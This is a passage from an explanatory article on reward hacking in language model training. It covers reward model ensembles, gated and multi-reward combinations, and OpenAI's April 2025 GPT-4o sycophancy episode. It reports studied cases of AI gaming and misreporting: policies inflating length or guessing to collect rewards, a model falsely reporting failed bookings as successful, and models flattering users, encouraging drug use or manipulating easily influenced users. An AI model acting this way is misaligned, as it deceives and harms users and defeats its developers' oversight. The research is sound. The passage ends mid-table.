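On the assistant task, policies trained against the ensemble answered with lists about half the time. In the human comparisons, lists made up about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers. Reddit summaries became twice as long, and the passages they copied from the post roughly doubled in length. In the human comparisons, preferred summaries were only slightly longer than rejected ones.

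News summaries changed in the opposite direction, becoming shorter and including fewer numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer specific claims is less likely to contradict the article. All the reward models gave such summaries higher scores, and ensembles of either kind improved the results on this task only slightly.

The reward models in an ensemble can agree on such exploits because they all extend the same pattern beyond the data. If five reward models have all learned to favour length, they may all give a very long summary a very high score. They then disagree least on the outputs they misjudge most. These exploits resemble the difficult inputs in Eckhardt and Lee's argument, which nearly every version of a program gets wrong.

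Eisenstein and colleagues identified these exploits by how much the outputs differed from those of the starting policy and from the human comparisons. They did not ask people whether the new outputs were worse, and some of the lists may have been useful. Doubling the length of a summary is more clearly a failure, because a summary is meant to be brief.

### Why the two papers sound so different

Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles that take the minimum score or penalise variance "practically" eliminate overoptimisation in best-of-n selection, and prevent it in reinforcement learning when combined with a small KL penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded that ensembles mitigate reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Their measurements conflict less than their conclusions, since both found that ensembles outperform single reward models and that overoptimisation can still occur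 in reinforcement learning when the KL penalty is weak or absent.

The source of the preferences explains part of the difference. In the simulated experiments, the gold model defined a good answer, so its quirks counted as quality. The reversed labels were also random, and random mistakes don't lead every reward model to favour the same feature. Human comparisons can contain consistent tendencies, such as a slight preference for longer summaries, which all members of an ensemble can learn and exaggerate.

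The two groups also looked for different evidence. Coste and colleagues relied mainly on the gold score, with a few sample answers. Eisenstein and colleagues counted lists, words and numbers, which can reveal an exploit even if the evaluating model scores it highly. They also used a second evaluator, a PaLM 2 language model not trained on their human comparisons, and it detected more reward hacking than the larger reward model did. An evaluator trained on the same comparisons as the ensemble apparently shares some of its errors.

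Finally, Coste and colleagues measured the effect of optimisation by tracking the gold reward during a training run, while Eisenstein and colleagues trained a separate policy for each KL penalty roughly until it stopped improving. A policy that is still improving may not have found the exploits available at its KL distance. The evidence from human comparisons is therefore the better guide to ordinary use, although neither group had people judge the final answers.

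### Cheaper and merged ensembles

Running five reward models takes about five times as much compute as running one, and pretraining each of them separately takes far more. Researchers have therefore since tried to get the benefits of an ensemble from something closer to a single model.

Several reward models can share almost all of their parameters. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) trained ten small output layers on top of one fixed language model. This took about 9 gigabytes of storage, whereas ten separate reward models with 2 billion parameters each would have needed roughly 90. *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (2025) describes a similar design that uses the lowest of the output layers' scores to temper the reward. The output layers all receive the same internal description of an answer, so if the shared model fails to represent what makes an answer bad, none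 of them can detect it.

WARM, a weight-averaging method that Ramé and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains several reward models from the same starting point and averages their parameters instead of their scores, which leaves only one model to run. Averaging can cancel some of the accidental differences between the models, but it also removes the disagreement that a variance penalty needs. It can't remove a preference that all the models learned from their data. In *Alignment Tampering* (2026), reinforcement learning against a WARM reward model still amplified a bias present in the comparisons.

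In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) create the diversity inside one model. They make eight copies of some of the model's internal layers. One copy processes every word, and the other seven specialise, with the model choosing two, four or six of them for each word. After training the model on human comparisons, they average the eight copies into one, giving the copy that processes every word 75% of the weight. The merged model scored answers as fast as an ordinary reward model, while an ensemble of four took about four times as long. Training took about two hours, compared with one for a single reward model and four for the ensemble.

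The experiments used language models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger reward model trained on the same comparisons provided the gold reward. With an ordinary reward model, the gold reward rose early and then collapsed. With the merged model, it peaked higher and ended much higher, but it still declined after its peak.

Fu and Xue also had a language model, GPT-4.1 nano, compare the policies' answers. The policy trained with the six-copy version won 22.0% of its comparisons against one trained with an ensemble's mean and lost 17.6%, with the rest tied. The four-copy version lost to the mean more often than it won. Both versions beat the policy trained with the ensemble's minimum, by 28.3% to 11.5% and 27.0% to 9.6%. The six-copy version is thus a modest improvement over the mean and takes much less computation to run than an ensemble. The results are also further evidence that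 the minimum isn't generally the best choice.

All of these methods save money by giving the members a common starting point, which Eisenstein and colleagues found limits their diversity. None of them replaces an ensemble whose members were pretrained differently.

### Judges from different model families

More diversity might come from different data or from models by different companies. In a 2022 experiment that Eisenstein and colleagues discuss, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate sets of human comparisons, then trained a policy against one and used the other to check it. Both models' scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the policy moved away from its starting point. Separate data therefore made some exploitation visible, though the two models still had the same pretraining data.

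*Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) found a clearer benefit in image inpainting, where a model fills in a missing part of a picture. Individual reward models had different biases in brightness, composition and colour, and averaging their preferences gave the best results across the benchmarks and image models tested. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason for such gains, proving that if a proxy is close to the gold reward on the starting model's outputs, the improvement from training against the proxy carries over to the gold reward. Averaging brings the proxy closer to the gold reward to the extent that the reward models' errors cancel.

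Afrin and Shihab use a standard formula to express how much errors cancel. If J judges have errors of equal size and the average correlation between the errors is ρ, averaging the judges reduces the error as much as averaging

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges would. In tests with judges from three model families, panels of four were worth only about 1.5 independent judges. This corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56, and at that correlation even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The true figures may be somewhat better, because the researchers measured errors against another model's scores, and that model's own mistakes look like errors that all the judges share. These tests also don't establish whether judges from different families work better together than judges from the same family, since both of the two-judge panels came from a single family.

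They also compared ways of combining the scores of five judges, which had to pick the best of 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Using the mean score led to 12 correct picks, using the minimum or penalizing disagreement each led to 13, and the best single judge made 9. A difference of one problem is too small to show which way of combining scores is better. The model that wrote the answers got only about 3% of them right, so the judges often had no correct answer to choose.

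Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, tested judges from different families under stronger optimisation pressure. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters on school mathematics without giving it the correct answers. Its reward was the logarithm of the probability that a judge would output "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. When the model judged its own answers, its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%. With much longer training, the reward kept rising but accuracy collapsed. The model had learned to repeat its final answer and to add phrases such as "the only logical conclusion is that this is the correct answer".

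The researchers then averaged the rewards from four evaluators: the policy itself and models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. Averaging logarithms penalizes disagreement more than averaging probabilities does. If three evaluators give an answer a 99% chance of being correct and the fourth gives it 1%, the reward is the same as if all four had given it about 31%. An answer that all four gave 50% would earn a higher reward. Training therefore strongly favored answers that satisfied all four evaluators.

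The reward rose more smoothly than with one evaluator, but accuracy again collapsed while the reward kept rising. This happened because most of the evaluators endorsed the same formulaic reasoning, even though they came from four different families.

Giving the evaluators a few correct answers worked much better. When Rentschler and Roberts included the true answer in the evaluators' instructions for 10% of the problems, accuracy remained stable throughout the extended training. When they did so for only 1%, accuracy declined slightly. On problems where the evaluators had the true answer, they could compare the policy's answer with it, so persuasive reasoning no longer helped a wrong answer pass.

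## Rewards that require every quality at once

The reward models in an ensemble all estimate the same thing, usually how much people would like an answer. But developers often want an answer to have several qualities, such as being helpful and harmless. They can train a separate reward model for each quality, but they must then combine scores that measure different things.

Developers usually combine rewards for different qualities in a weighted sum. Suppose someone asks how to make a strong drain cleaner. A reply with a detailed but dangerous recipe might score 5 for helpfulness and −3 for harmlessness, while a reply that recommends a safe product might score 1 for each. With equal weights, both replies total 2, because the recipe's helpfulness offsets its danger. Adding a reward to the sum also dilutes the others, which OpenAI suspects contributed to the flattery in its GPT-4o update of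 April 2025.

### The probability of being good in every respect

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed a sum that behaves more like a conjunctive rule. They first turn each score into a probability. An answer counts as good on some quality if a person would prefer it, on that quality, to a reference answer to the same request. According to the reward model, the probability of this is

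σ(score − reference score), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x).

The goal is a policy that writes what the starting model would write if it wrote only good answers. By Bayes' rule, the probability of each answer should then be proportional to

starting probability × probability that the answer is good.

Training with a KL penalty of weight β, if it reaches the optimum, makes the probability of each answer proportional to

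starting probability × e^(reward / β).

With β = 1, the two expressions match if the reward is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good. Other values of β strengthen or weaken the preference for good answers.

When there are several qualities, an answer should be good on all of them. If the judgements are independent, the probability of this is the product of the separate probabilities, and taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

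reward = log σ(score 1 − reference 1) + log σ(score 2 − reference 2) + …

The table applies this formula to the two replies about drain cleaner, with both reference scores set to zero, and to a third reply that fools both reward models.

| Reply | Scores | Plain sum | Probability of being good on each | Probability of being good on both | Transformed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous recipe | 5, −3 | 2 | 0.99, 0.05 | 0.05 | −3.06 |
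| Safe product | 1, 1 | 2 | 0.73, 0.73 | 0.53 | −0.63 |
| Exploit of both models | 4, 4 | 8 | 0.98, 0.98 | 0.96 | −0.04 |

The transformed reward clearly favours the safe product over the dangerous recipe. It also directs training towards improving whichever quality is failing. Raising the recipe's harmlessness from −3 to −2 would add 0.92 to its reward, while raising its helpfulness from 5 to 6 would add only 0.004. Unlike the minimum over an ensemble, this reward still depends on every score.

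The exploit still gets the higher reward, as it would under any rule that rewards high scores, but by a much smaller margin. With β = 1, training on the plain sum would multiply the exploit's probability relative to the safe product's by about 400, while training on the transformed reward would multiply it by 1.8. Wang and colleagues make a similar comparison between two answers that would beat the reference 99% and 99.9% of the time. A person would hardly notice the difference, and a reward model probably can't measure it reliably, yet training on raw scores multiplies the second answer's probability relative to the first's by ten. Training on the transformed reward increases it by only about 1%.

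### What the independence assumption covers

For this derivation, Wang and colleagues assume that, for a fixed request and answer, the verdict on one quality doesn't affect the verdict on another. The verdicts are partly random because people disagree about answers. Helpfulness and harmlessness can still be correlated across answers under this assumption, which is different from the conditional independence that would prevent proxy gaming.

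This assumption matters little for the example. Whatever the dependence between the two verdicts, the probability of being good on both would lie between 0.46 and 0.73 for the safe product and between 0.04 and 0.05 for the dangerous recipe, so the safe product would still score far higher.

The more important assumption is that the reward models give the right probabilities. The derivation doesn't make it rare for both to approve the same bad answer. The transformation therefore stops a high score on one reward making up for a low score on the other, but a policy can still learn to produce bad answers that both models approve.

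### Experiments with helpfulness and harmlessness

Wang and colleagues trained one reward model for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, each with 220 million parameters. They used Anthropic's published human comparisons of chatbot replies, about 44,000 for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness, and set aside half of each set for training the policy. The policy was a small version of Google's PaLM 2.

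The method requires choosing reference scores instead of weights. If the reference for one quality is low, most answers soon exceed it, and training then concentrates on the other quality. When the researchers trained for harmlessness alone, they used replies such as "I can't answer that" as the reference. Refusals can't serve as a standard for helpfulness, so for that quality they sampled 64 replies to each request from the starting model and estimated the score that 85% of its replies would fall below.

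They used lower references for the combined reward because satisfying both conditions is harder. In best-of-n selection, they used the starting model's median for both qualities, and in reinforcement learning they raised the helpfulness reference to the 75th percentile. They compared the method with weighted sums of the raw scores, trying nine weightings and reporting the best. They counted a reply as successful if a larger reward model scored it above the starting model's median on both qualities.

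The transformed sum produced more successful replies than the weighted sum, both in best-of-n selection with up to 191 replies and in reinforcement learning at every KL distance. At small KL distances, the policy has had little opportunity to exploit the reward models, and Wang and colleagues attribute the advantage there to requiring both qualities. At larger distances, the weighted sum led to overoptimisation and the gap widened. The two scores of a typical reply were also closer together with the transformed sum, as one would expect if a high score on one quality could not make up for a low score on the other.

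The transformation also helped when they trained on one quality at a time. Policies trained on raw helpfulness scores wrote many lists, and policies trained on raw harmlessness scores often told people to see a therapist, doctor or lawyer. Both habits were much weaker in policies trained on transformed scores. At a KL distance of about 14, a policy trained on raw harmlessness scores gave similar replies to quite different questions.

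Both parts of the transformation are necessary. Subtracting the reference score without taking the log-sigmoid did not change the helpfulness results. Taking the log-sigmoid with a reference of zero for every request made them worse, because a score of 2 may be excellent for one request and poor for another. The table above uses a reference of zero only for convenience.

The larger reward model used to evaluate the combined experiments was trained on the same dataset as the two smaller ones. Like the similar evaluator that Eisenstein and colleagues used, it may have missed some exploitation, so the true success rates may be lower. This matters less for comparing the two methods, since the same model evaluated both. In the experiments with a single quality, a separate PaLM 2 model also preferred the policies trained on transformed scores.

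### A threshold for each score

The log-sigmoid gradually reduces the reward for high scores, starting from a reference that the developer chooses. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead tried to find where each score stops being useful. They studied rewards that combine several simpler reward models, each covering a different aspect of language quality. A higher component score goes with better text only up to some threshold.

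Developers can find the threshold by training a policy to maximise a component without a KL penalty, and plotting a more trusted evaluation against the component's score during training. The threshold is the score at which the evaluation peaks. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) describes this procedure for a single learned reward model, with a gold model providing the evaluation.

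Training then becomes a constrained problem, in which the policy should stay as close as possible to the starting model while each component's average score reaches its threshold. The standard way to solve such a problem is to give each constraint a weight, called a Lagrange multiplier, and maximise

−KL distance + multiplier 1 × (average score 1 − threshold 1) + multiplier 2 × (average score 2 − threshold 2) + …

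After each training batch, a multiplier rises if its component's average score is below the threshold and falls if the average is above it. For example, with a threshold of 0.6 and a step size of 0.1, an average score of 0.4 raises the multiplier by 0.02, and an average of 0.7 lowers it by 0.01. If the multiplier can become negative, it also pushes a score above the threshold back down.

The developer therefore doesn't have to choose fixed weights. Once a component reaches its threshold, its weight falls, so a policy can't make up for a shortfall on one component by collecting more points on another.

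Moskovitz and colleagues found that correlation between the components significantly affects where the thresholds lie. Suppose one component scores relevance and another scores politeness, but both also reward length. When a policy trains on relevance alone, a relevance score of 6 might consist of 4 points for actual relevance and 2 for length. When it trains on both components, length raises both scores, so a relevance score of 6 might instead consist of 3 points for actual relevance and 3 for length. Quality may then peak at a different relevance score, and a threshold found by training on each component separately could be wrong for the combination.

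They report that keeping each component within its useful range improved performance in evaluation. They also developed a method that searches for the thresholds during a single training run. But Wang and colleagues point out that finding the thresholds requires knowing the true quality of the outputs. If the trusted evaluation misses the same flaws as the components, the resulting thresholds will be too high.

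### Gaming the combination

The gaming discussed so far occurs when a score stops tracking the quality it stands for. Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Multi-Reward Hacking* that combining rewards can cause gaming even if each reward measures what it is supposed to.

Their main example combines a reward for correctly answering a math problem with a reward for using fewer than 200 tokens. A program can check both conditions accurately. They trained one model on correctness alone and another on the sum of the two rewards, then asked both for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21. The first model worked through the problem in 205 tokens and correctly answered 4. The second wrote 8 tokens and incorrectly answered 1, but it still earned the brevity reward without exploiting any flaw in the length check.

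Li and colleagues call this multi-reward hacking. A combined reward exhibits it if, for every policy that maximises the combined reward, another policy scores lower on the combined reward but higher on the true reward. This is a stricter condition than Skalse and colleagues' definition of a hackable proxy, because one of the two policies must maximise the combined reward.

A small model with two possible behaviours shows how this happens. The first three columns below follow from settings that Li and colleagues use, and the rest show the average reward under three ways of combining the conditions. In the last column, a wrong answer scores 0, a correct long answer scores 0.5 and a correct short answer scores 1.

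| Behaviour | Correct | Short | Both | Sum of the rewards | Reward only if both hold | Brevity counts only if correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the answer | 91% | 10% | 10% | 1.01 | 0.10 | 0.505 |
| Guess briefly | 10% | 100% | 10% | 1.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Guessing earns more under the sum because brevity is easier to achieve reliably than correctness. If the developer values correctness nine times as much as brevity, working out the answer is worth 0.83 to them and guessing is worth 0.19. Whether the outcome counts as gaming depends on how much the developer values each quality. With the numbers in the table, guessing is worse for the developer if they value correctness at least about 1.11 times as much as brevity.

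For this kind of model, Li and colleagues consider any rule that treats both conditions alike and rewards satisfying one more than satisfying neither. They prove that if the secondary condition is easier to satisfy reliably, training leads to the behaviour that favours it, even if the policy is initially more likely to produce the other behaviour. The proof uses average updates in place of the random updates of actual training. The change can be very slow, taking about a million updates in one of their calculations.

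One could object that the brevity reward was a poor proxy all along, because brevity is valuable only when the answer is correct, and a sum of rewards can't express that. The disagreement is mostly about whether to blame the brevity reward or the way the rewards are combined. Testing the brevity reward separately would only confirm that it measures length accurately, so a developer has to examine the combination to find the problem.

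### Nearly every combination rule failed

The researchers tested this by training language models with 1.7 to 30 billion parameters on mathematics and programming. Correctness was always the main reward. Two secondary rewards, for brevity and fast program execution, were compatible with it because some correct answers satisfy them. Two others were deliberately flawed. One rewarded negative answers to mathematics problems, although the correct answer was negative in only about 5% of them. The other rewarded programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, which no correct program did.

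The table gives mathematics results for two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each figure is the percentage of new problems that the model answered correctly in at least one of four attempts.

| Training reward | 1.7B, brevity | 1.7B, negative answers | 4B, brevity | 4B, negative answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 14.0 | 14.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Correctness only | 48.1 | 48.1 | 63.4 | 63.4 |
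| Equal weights | 13.8 | 2.6 | 22.0 | 4.1 |
| 90% correctness, 10% secondary | 20.2 | 4.0 | 21.3 | 61.6 |
| Minimum (both required) | 14.2 | 38.7 | 21.9 | 5.1 |
| Constrained training | 14.0 | 3.5 | 22.2 | 4.0 |
| Secondary reward only if correct | 45.3 | 49.4 | 58.1 | 63.2 |

With equal weights, the models trained for brevity wrote answers of about 9 tokens, and the models rewarded for negative answers gave them almost every time. In programming, the smaller model learned to write programs that printed a constant without reading their input. When the secondary reward was for programs that finished within 3 milliseconds, the model solved none of the test problems, compared with 32.5% after training on correctness alone. The brevity results are better evidence that the combination is at fault than the negative-answer results, because rewarding negative answers is a bad idea however developers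 combine it with other rewards.

Giving the secondary reward a small weight didn't reliably help. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), writes several answers to the same problem and compares their rewards. It subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight answers to a hard problem are wrong, but two are short and earn 0.1 for brevity. The short answers end up with about 1.73 and the others with −0.58. These values would be the same if brevity earned 1 or 0.001, because dividing by the standard deviation removes the weight. So on problems the model can't yet solve, it learns from brevity alone.

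This isn't the whole explanation, since a version of GRPO without the division also failed with equal weights. A small KL penalty didn't prevent the failure either, and a large one kept the model from learning much.

Li and colleagues also tested Wang and colleagues' transformed sum, which did no better than the plain sum because each reward was either 0 or 1. With the settings they used, an answer gets −4.25 if it satisfies neither condition, −2.25 if it satisfies one, and −0.25 if it satisfies both. Each condition adds two points, so after GRPO's adjustment the reward is identical to the plain sum. A steeper log-sigmoid would only make both steps larger. The test shows a limit of the method, but it provides little evidence about how the method performs on the graded scores that Wang and colleagues designed it for.

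The constrained method was also an adaptation. Moskovitz and colleagues used their multipliers to keep scores from rising too high, whereas here the goal was to encourage brevity while preserving correctness. The reward was correctness plus brevity times a multiplier, which started at 0.5 and fell whenever more than half of the answers were short. Once nearly all answers were short, the multiplier reached zero within about twenty updates, and training continued on correctness alone. By then, the policy had presumably stopped writing out solutions, so it had few good examples to learn from.

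### Why requiring both conditions also failed

Taking the minimum of the rewards is the rule most relevant to requiring several conditions, because when each reward is 0 or 1, the minimum is 1 only if every condition is met. A short wrong answer gets a reward of 0, so brevity can't make up for being wrong. But both models trained for brevity still ended up guessing.

The small model above suggests why. Working out the answer and guessing briefly each satisfy both conditions 10% of the time, so the conjunctive rule gives them the same average reward. The rule rewards lucky guesses but gives no credit to a correct solution that is slightly too long. When a model can't yet write short solutions, guessing may be the easiest way to get any reward.

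Unlike the sum, the conjunctive rule failed because it gave too little guidance towards the right behaviour. The larger model trained with this rule gave answers that were both correct and short 20.5% of the time. The same model managed 33.2% when brevity counted only for correct answers, so training with the conjunctive rule missed a policy that was better by the rule's own standard. The sum rewarded the wrong behaviour, and training found a policy that scored higher on the combined reward than the more accurate alternative did.

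When the conjunctive rule required an answer to be both correct and negative, only the 5% of problems with a negative solution could earn a reward. Always giving a negative answer raised the chance of being correct on those problems. The larger model gave negative answers 76% of the time and became less accurate than before training. The smaller model became more accurate, but less so than when it was trained on correctness alone. Adding a condition that most good outputs can't meet removes most of the useful training signal.

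### Making secondary rewards depend on correctness

Li and colleagues' remedy, called trust-anchored gating, chooses one reward as the anchor and multiplies the others by it. With correctness as the anchor and brevity as the only secondary reward, both 0 or 1, the formula is

reward = correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ).

They set λ to 1, which gives the rewards in the last column of the table with the two behaviours. Like a conjunctive rule, this gives no reward for brevity without correctness. But a correct long answer still gets half the reward, so the policy can first learn to solve problems and then to solve them briefly.

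This largely preserved accuracy, as the table of results shows. Compared with training on correctness alone, answers were 33% shorter for the smaller model and 44% shorter for the larger one, while accuracy was three to five percentage points lower. Varying λ between 0.25 and 4 made little difference. In programming, the gated reward matched the accuracy of correctness-only training and made programs somewhat faster.

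With the gated reward, the smaller model gave short wrong answers 39% of the time, compared with about 7% after training on correctness alone. A wrong answer gets no reward whatever its length, so the gated reward doesn't discourage stopping early on a problem the model would probably get wrong anyway.

The advantage also varied between models. A Qwen model with 30 billion parameters reached 70.8% accuracy when trained on correctness alone, 66.3% with gated brevity and 57.9% with the sum. When negative answers earned the secondary reward, training on the sum roughly matched correctness-only training for most of the run before collapsing to 4.4%, so a shorter experiment would have missed the failure. On two of Meta's Llama models, gated brevity reduced accuracy from 76.6% to 65.7% and 62.7%, while the constrained method stayed above 60% on both.

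A developer usually knows which reward matters most, but Li and colleagues propose a way to choose the anchor automatically. They train the model briefly on each reward alone and measure its per-token KL distance from the starting model. The reward that moves the model least becomes the anchor. The idea is that exploits tend to be outputs the starting model would almost never write, such as a bare number in reply to a hard problem, so a reward that is easy to exploit should move the model further.

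Li and colleagues' method prioritizes the reward that moves the model least, measured by KL distance. It selected correctness in every setting they tested, and the secondary rewards moved the models between 2.8 and 23 times as far as correctness did. However, Li and colleagues acknowledge that a small change doesn't guarantee that a reward matches the target. An exploit that resembles the model's ordinary answers, such as a slightly more confident tone, could produce a small KL distance and make a bad reward look trustworthy. The method also assumes that one reward deserves priority, which isn't obvious for helpfulness and harmlessness.

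### A search agent with five rewards

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a similar failure in a 4-billion-parameter model that answered questions by running searches. The main reward was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how much an answer's words overlap with the correct answer's. A second reward encouraged answers supported by the retrieved text. Three penalties discouraged too many searches, repeated searches and malformed commands.

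Verma first added the five components together. After 500 training steps, about 26.8% of the model's answers exactly matched the correct ones, averaged across the test sets. By step 1,000, the training reward had risen to about 0.50, but exact matches had fallen to 19.9%. The model had learned to search sparingly and produce answers that looked well supported, which earned points even when the answers were wrong. At step 1,302, training collapsed and the outputs became excessively long. Doubling the length limit only delayed the next collapse until step 1,416.

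The replacement was a smooth version of gating:

reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (sum of the other four components).

The factor F1 × σ(F1) is 0 for a completely wrong answer, about 0.31 when F1 is 0.5, and about 0.73 for a perfect answer. If the other components add up to 0.4, a wrong answer earns 0.4 under the plain sum but nothing under the gated version. With the gate, an answer with an F1 of 0.5 earns 0.62 and a perfect one earns 1.29. Verma prefers this to a gate that opens only for fully correct answers, because it gives the model some guidance as its answers get closer to correct.

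The gate also removes penalties when the answer is wrong. If the penalty for excessive searching is 0.6 points, a model that searches excessively and gets the answer completely wrong loses nothing. A developer who wants to discourage wasteful behaviour regardless of the result would have to keep that penalty outside the gate.

Verma reports that gating stopped the gaming and that, in a separate comparison, removing the gate worsened results without causing a complete collapse. Training on F1 alone did collapse, with the model searching excessively, so the secondary rewards seem to have been useful as well as risky. These are one practitioner's experiments on one task, and some of the tests that removed individual components never finished.

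Verma also warns that gating doesn't help if the model almost never gets an answer right, because the gate stays closed and the model can't learn from the secondary rewards. Verma suggests training on examples of good answers first, giving partial credit, or starting with easier problems. Li and colleagues' theorem likewise guarantees the right behaviour only if the model has some chance of being correct.

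Gating makes the correctness score the most important part of the reward, because a wrong answer that passes the correctness check can receive all the other rewards too. Li and colleagues compared mathematics answers with known solutions and ran programs against tests. Verma's F1 score is easier to raise without finding the right answer, and Verma notes that the model could improve it by guessing better.

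## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users so heavily that the company withdrew it within days. OpenAI had trained the model on several reward signals and run several kinds of tests before the release. Most of what is known about the episode comes from two OpenAI posts, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (29 April) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May).

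The update changed GPT-4o, which was then the default model in ChatGPT, a service that around 500 million people used each week. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had decided that the model's behavior was unacceptable. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives before each conversation, to reduce how much the model flattered users. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

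*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, reports that one user mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it "has potential". *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, describes another user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating it, which ChatGPT wrote. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Researchers call this behaviour sycophancy.

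### A reward for answers that users liked

OpenAI rates answers during training with signals for several qualities, including whether they are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. A thumbs-down is often an informative proxy for whether an answer serves the user, because it usually means something went wrong. But people can rate an answer before they can find out whether its advice was good, and OpenAI noted that user feedback can favour agreeable answers.

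The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize* describes a study of 2,405 people by Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues, in which some participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot. Participants preferred sycophantic models, even though a single conversation with one made them up to 28% less willing to apologise or resolve the conflict.

The update also included newer training data and changes to memory, which lets ChatGPT use information from past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not say what that signal measured.

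An invented example shows how this can happen with a weighted sum. Suppose the primary reward gives a candid answer 2 points and a flattering one 1 point, while the user-feedback reward gives them 0 and 3. With weights of 80% on the primary reward and 20% on user feedback, the candid answer scores 1.6 and the flattering one 1.4. With weights of 70% and 30%, the scores swap. The ranking reverses when user feedback reaches 25%, so two or three small changes toward user feedback can each look harmless when tested separately but cause flattery together.

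Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI's teams reached a similar conclusion, that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Their report describes the company's own investigation, so it isn't independent confirmation. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and published neither the weights nor a comparison between otherwise identical models trained with and without the new signal.

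### A controlled comparison at Meta

Meta did run such a comparison, with a different signal. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of the Meta AI chatbot would give an answer a heart, called a Love reaction. Users did so for only about 0.1% of messages. The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight on predicted Love reactions. All three had weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. Each version answered at least a million requests from real users.

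| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The models became more cheerful, and they also learned to exploit goodbyes. People often leave a Love reaction at the end of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version with the highest weight on Love reactions sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had given no sign of leaving. Both versions trained for these reactions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

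The researchers paired each reward with its own set of requests, which may be why the rewards for helpfulness and safety did not prevent this. A farewell in reply to a request from the Love set could get a high score without being checked for helpfulness.

### Making user approval a condition

OpenAI has not reported trying a conjunctive rule, so the effect of one on its training can only be inferred. If the primary reward gave flattering answers clearly lower scores, requiring a high enough minimum score on it would have stopped users' approval from compensating. In the invented example, a minimum of 1.5 excludes the flattering answer however much people like it, but a minimum of 0.5 lets it through.

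A strict conjunctive rule would also have required users to like every rewarded answer. The candid answer in the example got no points from users, so it would have earned nothing. Han and colleagues observed that their Love model sometimes penalised appropriate refusals for the same reason. Requiring user approval could therefore have made the flattery worse. Gating users' approval by the primary reward, as Li and colleagues gated brevity by correctness, seems better suited to this case. Han and colleagues similarly suggest remedying the repeated goodbyes by optimising for Love reactions only where the helpfulness score is high, but they did not test this.

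### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested an additional condition about five months before OpenAI's update. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users in four settings: therapy-like conversations, bookings that failed because of a software error, advice about risky decisions, and politics. These settings covered 28 situations, such as gambling or theft, with about 128,000 opening scenarios. In each round, other language models played the users and rated the conversations, and the researchers trained Llama towards the best-rated conversations and away from the worst-rated.

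Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds. The policy encouraged drug use when a user wanted encouragement, and reported failed bookings as successful. In the therapy setting, the researchers then changed the setup so that only a minority of users gave exploitable ratings. These users' background notes suggested they were easily influenced. Even when they made up 2% of all users, the policy learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice. An average over all users would hardly reveal this problem.

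Williams and colleagues next had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations from the training data. This works like a conjunctive rule, since a conversation served as a good example only if the user liked it and the judge rated it harmless. They tried several versions of the judge, which often reduced the harm, but none worked reliably. In the booking setting, the policy stopped lying about failed bookings and instead learned to talk people out of booking, for example by questioning whether they wanted to travel in such weather. The judge often did not flag this as harmful. In therapy and politics, the judge caught most of the harmful conversations, but the policy still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

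The researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad answers, so the experiment can't establish how often real people reward them. It suggests that adding a second condition may redirect gaming towards whatever that condition's judge fails to detect. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed little or no change in the trained models, so a developer who relies on such tests before a release could miss the gaming.

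### The decision to release

OpenAI's review before the release provided a second set of conditions, this time for the model as a whole instead of single answers.

| Check | What it examined | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
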